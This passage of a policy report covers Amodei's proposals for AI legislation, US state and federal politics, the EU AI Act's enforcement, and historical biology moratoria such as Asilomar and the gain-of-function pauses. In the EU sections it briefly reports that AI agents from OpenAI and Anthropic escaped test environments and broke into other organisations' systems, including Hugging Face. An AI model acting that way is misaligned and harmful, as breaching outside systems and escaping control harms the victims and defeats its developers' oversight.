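Amodei's demands have grown over the same period. In June 2025 he wanted companies to disclose their safety policies. A year later, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that he considered transparency laws insufficient. He wanted outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted an agency that could block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

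He had hoped disclosure would provide the evidence for stricter rules. But the evidence he cited in June came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide. The disclosure laws seem to have done little to change his mind, though they may have made stricter rules easier to propose.

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* gives the gist of each:

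1. Companies assess the risks of an advanced model before they train it or use it internally.
2. Independent experts test models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

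The wait is the most original of these, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The wait would be hard to police without embedded evaluators. A law would probably also need to exempt safety research, as Anthropic does in its own voluntary 14-day wait, since a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults. But work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and companies would be tempted to claim the exemption for as much of their research as possible.

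Critics who favour a ban on superintelligence think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports its direction but doubts that tests and audits would constrain a reluctant company, which could write a risk report that satisfies the rules but reveals little. He agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further than Congress, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. The last position goes against Anthropic's financial interest.

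### Who writes the rules

Amodei's plan drew the familiar objection that it would lead to regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that if regulation targets companies with large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also criticizes Amodei for not saying how to keep regulators in check.

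The first complaint is weak as a description of the state laws, because a new company has few duties until it earns $500 million a year, and by then it can afford lawyers. Le Pogam's worry about regulators is more serious for a law that would let officials block models, though Congress could limit that power by allowing appeals to the courts.

Large companies can also benefit by making the rules lighter for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill while legislators were working on it. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that amendments postponed its start from 2027 to 2028, ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and protected companies' confidential information during audits. The amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and a safety group. This looks more like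 ordinary bargaining than capture, especially since legislators kept the yearly audits despite objections from TechNet, an industry coalition.

Audits may be more vulnerable to capture, because companies usually choose and pay their auditors. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could win more business. California's law adds to the temptation to hire a lenient auditor, since having an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed AI verifiers, replies that under the FRONTIER Act the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved inadequate. That would help if officials noticed poor work before a disaster, but nobody has tried this system on frontier AI yet.

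### What a patchwork of laws costs

The most prominent estimate of what state AI laws cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group of technology companies. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects if businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much state laws slow adoption and how productive AI would otherwise make people, both of which he had to assume.

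The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. Legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, but only a handful deal with frontier models. If ten companies each spent $50 million a year complying with the frontier laws, the total would be $500 million, less than 1% of the $60 billion a year that Wagener's figure implies. There seems to be no independent estimate of the actual cost.

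At a debate in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of the trouble with a patchwork of state laws. Some states require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He worries most about small businesses, which may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. The frontier laws hardly affect small businesses, and they are similar enough that a large developer can follow the strictest one everywhere. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so most developers cannot ignore them.

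### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They will still need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override the veto.

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals, but finds no consensus on which could become law. Members also disagree about preemption and about which committee should be in charge. The votes against data centres in November suggest that public concern has grown, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus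 on AI safety. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential". But at the December debate, Butler said he did not expect Trump to sign an AI bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

Their caution seems justified. A bill needs Republican votes and probably Trump's signature, and the main thing Democrats could offer in return is relief from state laws. Trahan's change to a federal minimum makes the bill safer for California and Illinois, but it also makes the bill harder to pass because it removes most of that relief.

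States will probably act before the federal government does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia's bill in Utah will test whether a Republican legislature is willing to defy the White House.

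## The European Union's AI Act

Unlike California, the European Union can keep a dangerous model off the market. Its AI Act, a single law for 27 countries, applies to any general-purpose model sold there, wherever it was trained. A developer that moves its research abroad must therefore still comply unless it gives up European customers.

### How ChatGPT changed the draft

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and credit scoring, and left most others alone. Models with no particular purpose did not fit this scheme, and the draft gave their developers no specific duties. The main requirement for chatbots would have been that people be told they were dealing with a machine.

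National governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, and the Future of Life Institute had lobbied for the Act to cover it. ChatGPT made the gap in the Act's coverage much harder to ignore. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who worked on the Act replied publicly to the institute's pause letter, saying they shared some of its concerns and promising rules tailored to the models behind products like ChatGPT. Their reply is probably the best evidence that the letter influenced legislation, though ChatGPT alone might have led to the same promise.

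That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral, and so did Germany, Aleph Alpha. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties, with a code of practice to fill in the details. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

### What the Act requires

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
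|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Duties for general-purpose models, with more for those posing "systemic risk" | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | €15 million or 3% |

The Act's prohibitions have little to do with catastrophic risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists bans on manipulative techniques, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company can break this ban without intending to make such images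 if its system foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. Legislators could apply the same test to a model that readily helps people make biological weapons, but they have not done so.

The duties for general-purpose models matter more for severe risk. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. For models on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

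The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. When negotiators chose this figure, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The threshold will also miss some capable models, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that training requires. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

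### The code of practice and who signed it

Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to decide in advance which risks they would consider unacceptable, test their models against those limits and send the results to the Commission's AI Office. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must also assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The Commission published this guidance 15 months after the code to clarify the code's wording.

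OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and must show in some other way that it complies. Refusing had few consequences for Meta at first, since the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

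### A year without fines

In that first year, compliance was poor even with the easy duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data or none at all. Regulators also struggled to examine the most dangerous models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos without getting access to it, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it.

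The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 count more heavily against the code. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it and had been subject to the Act's duties for almost a year, but their models still broke into other organisations' systems. The code may have helped officials learn of the attacks. Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before going public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The officials described these briefings as voluntary, so the companies might have given them even without the Act.

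### Enforcement from August to December 2026

On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. For a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

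The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, who represents AI developers in dealings with the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that about ten companies had received questions about security and about 20 about copyright and training data, including some in China (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). The security questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and how developers monitor models after release. The requests are only weakly binding. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores one risks a fine only after the Commission has sent another.

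The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has gone further. According to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents about the attacks, but the AI Office found them insufficient and demanded more. The companies' answers arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. It does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model or ordered one to change anything, though four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case.

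OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to the attacks, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, think this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Act does apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the law seems poorly suited to preventing accidents, because a developer would learn whether it covered a test only after the test had gone wrong.

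The Commission has a better argument. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as from use. The Next Web reports that Sol, OpenAI's flagship, was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, a pre-release exemption would hardly cover it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company keeps for its own use. Courts will probably have to decide.

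Enforcement also depends on staff and access to models. The AI Office employs around 125 people, which Benifei considers far too few. Some member states have not set up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce much of the rest of the Act. In November the Commission was still pressing Estonia to do so, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. A right to inspect a model is also much less useful if another government can forbid the developer to share it. European regulators waited months to test Mythos after American export control orders.

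### The omnibus law and who asked for it

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter calling for a two-year pause of the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled this out within days, but in November the Commission proposed a postponement as part of a package of changes known as the digital omnibus.

The letter deserves at most part of the credit, since a delay was already under discussion. In early June, Virkkunen had said that the EU should not rule one out if technical standards were late. InfoCom's *Ανοικτό το ενδεχόμενο αναβολής στους ευρωπαϊκούς κανόνες για την ΑΙ* (2025) reports that industry was lobbying to "stop the clock" until the standards were ready. Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy minister, called this reasonable only if there was a plan for the extra months, and said that postponing the rules for a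 year and doing nothing would be pointless. People who want a pause in AI development also face the demand for a plan to use the time.

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. It delayed them by 16 months for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and by 12 months for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the official reasons. Both problems were real. A company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard, for example. But governments and standards bodies had caused these problems themselves.

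The duties for the most capable models kept their original dates, even though the companies' letter had asked to pause those too. LB.ua's *Єврокомісія допускає відтермінування частини положень закону ЄС про штучний інтелект* (2025) reports that the Trump administration also urged the EU to drop the code of practice. The EU published it anyway. The two sets of rules probably fared differently because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, whereas the systemic-risk rules affect about ten developers, most of them foreign and already signed up to the code. Competitive pressure therefore weakened the Act mainly where the opponents were European and the rules were not ready.

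The Act also proved harder to abandon than a company's promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause by rewriting its own policy, whereas the postponement took eight months of public negotiation, during which legislators added the ban on sexual images. They set fixed dates this time but could postpone them again. The EU also dropped a separate plan to make it easier to sue AI companies for harm.

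### Whether the Act drives AI away

Europeans have had to wait for AI products. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its American launch, because of questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta withheld a model that could interpret images during a dispute over its use of Europeans' data. These cases are decent evidence that Europe's rules as a whole delay products, but much weaker evidence that the AI Act does, because they all happened before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the companies mostly blamed other European laws.

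Investment figures are even harder to interpret. North America received 86% of AI venture capital in the first half of 2026, according to a UN agency figure quoted in Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026). But the United States was far ahead before anyone proposed the Act, and it is also far ahead of countries without such a law. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. The American figure is 24 times the British one, while the American economy is about eight times as large. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so American investors' greater capital, the size of the home market and the location of the leading laboratories must explain a good deal of the gap.

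Researchers cannot easily isolate the Act's effect, because it applies to every member state at once and companies could anticipate it from 2021. The Commission's omnibus proposal to delay the high-risk duties may help. If those duties were deterring investors, investment in European recruitment and medical AI should have risen after the proposal, relative to investment in AI for uses that the Act barely regulates. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet.

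### What happened to apps under the data protection law

The best-known evidence that European regulation suppresses innovation comes from the GDPR, the privacy law that Italy used against ChatGPT. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters.

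The harm from losing apps depends on how much people would have used them, so the researchers built an economic model of which apps people use and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one. In this model, developers cannot tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so a law that makes launching more expensive also prevents some apps that would have succeeded. The researchers estimate that in the long run the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. They do not put a value on the privacy that people gained.

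The study mainly compares the periods before and after the law. The GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer lives, so there was no large group of similar but unaffected apps for comparison. Google also tightened its own technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may account for some of the fall. The fall is so large that the GDPR probably still had a substantial effect, but the exact figures are less certain.

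The comparison does not fit frontier AI well. A €100,000 compliance cost will deter a student with an idea for an app but will hardly affect a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run. The comparison fits the high-risk duties much better, because a small company that sells recruitment software would have to meet them. Also, losing new apps is an unwanted effect of a privacy law, but a safety law is partly meant to prevent the release of some models.

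### Whether companies changed their practice worldwide

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, claims in *Artificial intelligence* that the Act could set a global standard, as the GDPR did for privacy. Other countries have borrowed from it to some extent. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, is like the Act in setting extra duties for high-impact uses and for models trained with a lot of computing power. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill with tiers of risk. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

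It is easier to see whether a law has been copied than whether it has changed what laboratories do. There is good reason to expect some effect, since a developer usually sells the same model everywhere and would gain little from testing it only for Europeans. But most leading developers had published safety frameworks, or promised to, before the code existed, and 16 companies made that promise to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The code is more detailed and is backed by penalties, but it is hard to name a dangerous model that a company changed or held back because of it.

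OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the same month of 2026 that the Commission gained the power to fine them, so the Act may have influenced their decisions. But both companies attributed the pauses to the attacks, which would have alarmed them without any European law. KultureGeek reports that the Commission has asked how each company changed its risk assessments after the attacks. The Commission has not published the answers, which could show whether the Act contributed to those changes.

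## Pauses in biology, from recombinant DNA to mirror bacteria

Biologists have paused parts of their own research several times since 1974, mostly without a law like the AI Act requiring it. The 2023 letter on AI cited two of these pauses as precedents. The first pause, on recombinant DNA, is the most famous, and as far as anyone knows, every scientist observed it. But it lasted only seven months, and the danger turned out to be very small.

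### The experiment Paul Berg put off

Recombinant DNA is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He planned to put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course in June 1971, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it (Cook-Deegan 1997, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*). *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that escaped bacteria could spread cancer genes among people. Berg was annoyed but could not rule out the risk. In 1972 he made hybrid DNA without putting it into bacteria.

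Berg's caution was enough only while the technique was difficult, and in 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier method. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists began telephoning Berg for materials, planning what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and when he asked about the risks, they had not considered any. That summer, scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy asked Berg to chair a committee.

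### What the 1974 letter asked for

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in July. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

1. Giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not already carry, or new combinations of resistance that do not exist in nature.
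2. Linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses.

The committee asked only for caution in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting early the next year. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists would lose some worthwhile experiments.

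A biologist could easily tell whether an experiment was on this list, whereas the 2023 letter never defined "more powerful than GPT-4". Because a meeting was planned, nobody was promising to stop indefinitely. The eleven signatories also included Cohen and Boyer, who were giving up experiments they could do better than almost anyone else.

### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited lawyers and 16 reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists argued for days about risks that nobody could measure. On the last evening the lawyers explained that researchers might be personally liable if their work hurt someone, which Berg said "put the fear of God" into the audience. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and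 the participants approved it by a large majority the next morning.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) let most of the research resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment and listed experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
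|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
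| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered exhaust air, bacteria tested for their inability to spread |
| Too high for existing methods | Copying toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens | Do not do the experiment |

The most original part of the plan was to use weakened bacteria, so that a careless researcher would do less harm if the organism could not live outside the laboratory. The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules almost immediately, and the agency issued full guidelines in June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes two scales, one for the laboratory (P1 to P4) and one for the bacteria (EK1 to EK3). EK2 required a strain in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive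 outside. A litre of dense culture can hold a trillion bacteria, so about 10,000 might still survive a spill, which is why the guidelines also required safer laboratories.

The guidelines applied to NIH-funded research, and other federal agencies soon required them too. The NIH could revise them more easily than Congress could amend a law. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that by 1978 the NIH considered its first version unnecessarily strict. It relaxed the rules in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The pause and the early rules probably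 delayed the field by no more than two or three years in total.

### Cambridge imposes its own moratorium

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on recombinant DNA on the day the NIH released its guidelines. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked the university, warned that something like a Frankenstein could crawl out of the laboratory. In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an activist account from the time. The council extended the moratorium by three months, then in January 1977 by another 30 days, though Vellucci wanted 90 (Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*).

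Meanwhile a board of residents studied the question. None had done biological research, and they included a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. They visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The board unanimously recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with some additions, such as compulsory safety training. The council made these rules city law in February.

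Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology must be the main reason so many are there, but the city's rules evidently did not drive the industry away. Sam Lipson, who chairs the committee that enforces the rules, thinks companies valued knowing what a local government would require.

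### Why scientists complied

Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the voluntary pause and only two violations of the guidelines that followed it. At the University of California, San Francisco, in 1977, two researchers copied rat genes with a plasmid (a ring of bacterial DNA) that the NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, destroyed his bacteria and repeated the work with a plasmid that was certified but less safe. In 1980 the physician Martin Cline put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without proper permission. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Any count of violations covers only scientists who worked in the open, and outsiders could not have seen what the Soviet Union's secret weapons laboratories were doing.

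The small size of the field made it easier to comply. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their heads knew one another. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach in a larger and more competitive field. The researchers were also among the people most at risk from an accident, and many hoped that restraint would keep Congress from regulating them.

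The original pause probably held more because it was short and there was no commercial pressure to break it than because of the NIH, which often gets much of the credit. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold grants, which helps to explain why scientists followed the guidelines, but nobody enforced the pause itself. A biologist who put off one experiment could do others in the meantime on the same salary. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first important company based on the technique, until 1976. Berg believed that commercial prospects later helped to end interest in banning the research.

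### Objections to the Asilomar process

Asilomar is weak evidence that a pause can prevent a disaster, because there was probably no disaster to prevent. By February 1978 Berg could cite more than 250 studies that had given no sign of harm to people or the environment. Cells exchange DNA in nature far more often than scientists had realised, and hybrid organisms proved less threatening than expected. James Watson, another signatory of the 1974 letter, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

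He could not have known that in 1974, though, and a small chance of an epidemic was a good reason to wait seven months. Grace raises the harder question of whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. She imagines organisms that escape about once a month, with safety rules that halve the rate. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if one escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed.

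Critics also complained that scientists had made the decision for everyone else. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists there, "This group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio". The organisers left human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier but avoided questions that troubled many outsiders. Participants also had an interest in resuming work, and several noticed that their colleagues considered their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw another conflict of interest in letting the NIH regulate research it paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

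The Cambridge board shows that the public could have taken part without wrecking the research. Within a few months, its members reached much the same conclusion as the scientists. The NIH seems to have learned from this sort of criticism, since it added six non-biologists to its advisory committee at the end of 1978. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, at first doubted that they would understand the science but later thought they had calmed the politics. Openness still had a downside for the scientists, because some Cambridge residents took the voluntary pause as an admission that the work was dangerous.

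The guidelines also left out private industry. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, some of which would have covered companies, but none passed. According to Johnson, most companies decided to comply anyway. Grace concludes that they followed the rules more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident. But companies could also benefit from gaps in the rules. In 1978 Genentech beat university teams to producing human insulin by using a chemically synthesised gene, which the guidelines did not cover. One of the rival teams had to travel to a military laboratory in England to work with natural human DNA.

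### Viruses made more transmissible

By late 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, agreed to stop work of this kind for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, then resumed in countries whose governments had settled on safety rules.

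Like the 1974 pause, this one held partly because the signatories included most of the people who could do the work. But they said the pause would give them time to explain the benefits of the research and governments time to review their policies. They didn't make resuming depend on the result of any test. Journals published both teams' methods during the pause, so it didn't stop that knowledge from spreading.

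The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories. Dozens of government staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review proposed experiments. The department did not name the panel's members, and the panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the following years.

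A funding pause applies only to work that officials decide to include. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant for research on bat coronaviruses, some of it done in Wuhan, China. One of the viruses built there made laboratory mice sicker than the original virus did. Whether this counted as gain-of-function research became a bitter political argument after covid-19. The viruses in that experiment were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have caused the pandemic.

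In May 2025 President Trump ordered another funding pause, this time on "dangerous gain-of-function research", until the government had a new policy. He also ended American funding for such work in China and other countries with oversight he considered inadequate. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, and researchers complained that the definition officials were using was too vague. The order called for the new policy within 120 days, but officials missed the deadline, which prolonged the pause.

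These pauses also leave private laboratories free to continue. Cook-Deegan describes how this happened with test-tube fertilisation. The US government refused to fund research on it during most of the 1980s and 1990s, and private clinics paid for the work instead. Congressional analysts concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of controlling the research. In his order, Trump also asked officials for a plan to deal with research that has no federal funding, which suggests that the White House was aware of the problem.

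### Heritable gene editing

A change to the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo can pass to later generations. Cook-Deegan noted in 1997 that every country with an explicit policy on such changes restricted them. Germany made them a crime, while the NIH's committee said it would not "at present" consider proposals for them. Countries gave up little by restricting these changes while nobody could make them safely or reliably. In 2012, scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing DNA. In April 2015, a Chinese team reported that it had edited human embryos that could not develop into babies.

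An international summit took place in Washington that December in response. Its organisers, chaired by David Baltimore, declared that it would be "irresponsible" to edit an embryo for a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. They allowed laboratory research to continue and avoided the word "moratorium". No funder or regulator backed them, and they set no date for a decision.

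In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. He failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and the edits may not have reached all of the girls' cells. A third child was born in 2019. A Chinese court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethics documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

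Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans or the pregnancy, and some had advised him against it, but none stopped him or raised a public alarm. In 1971 Pollack had needed to persuade only Berg, who cared about his colleagues' opinion and gave way, whereas He Jiankui expected to be famous.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on the use of edited embryos in pregnancy. They proposed that governments ban it for perhaps five years, and then permit a specific use only after public notice and debate. Baltimore thought a moratorium too rigid. No such agreement followed, but national laws were already quite strict. A 2020 survey found that 75 countries prohibited the practice, a few with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. In May 2025, three organisations for gene and cell therapy, one of them an industry group,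 called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members develop treatments that patients do not pass on to their children, and could lose public trust if an edited baby turned out to be ill.

Companies have nevertheless begun to work on heritable editing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had raised $30 million from backers who included Sam Altman, and had considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said that it would not try to start a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. Manhattan Genomics in New York also wants to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing, so a company that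 wanted to sell the service would have a strong reason to go abroad.

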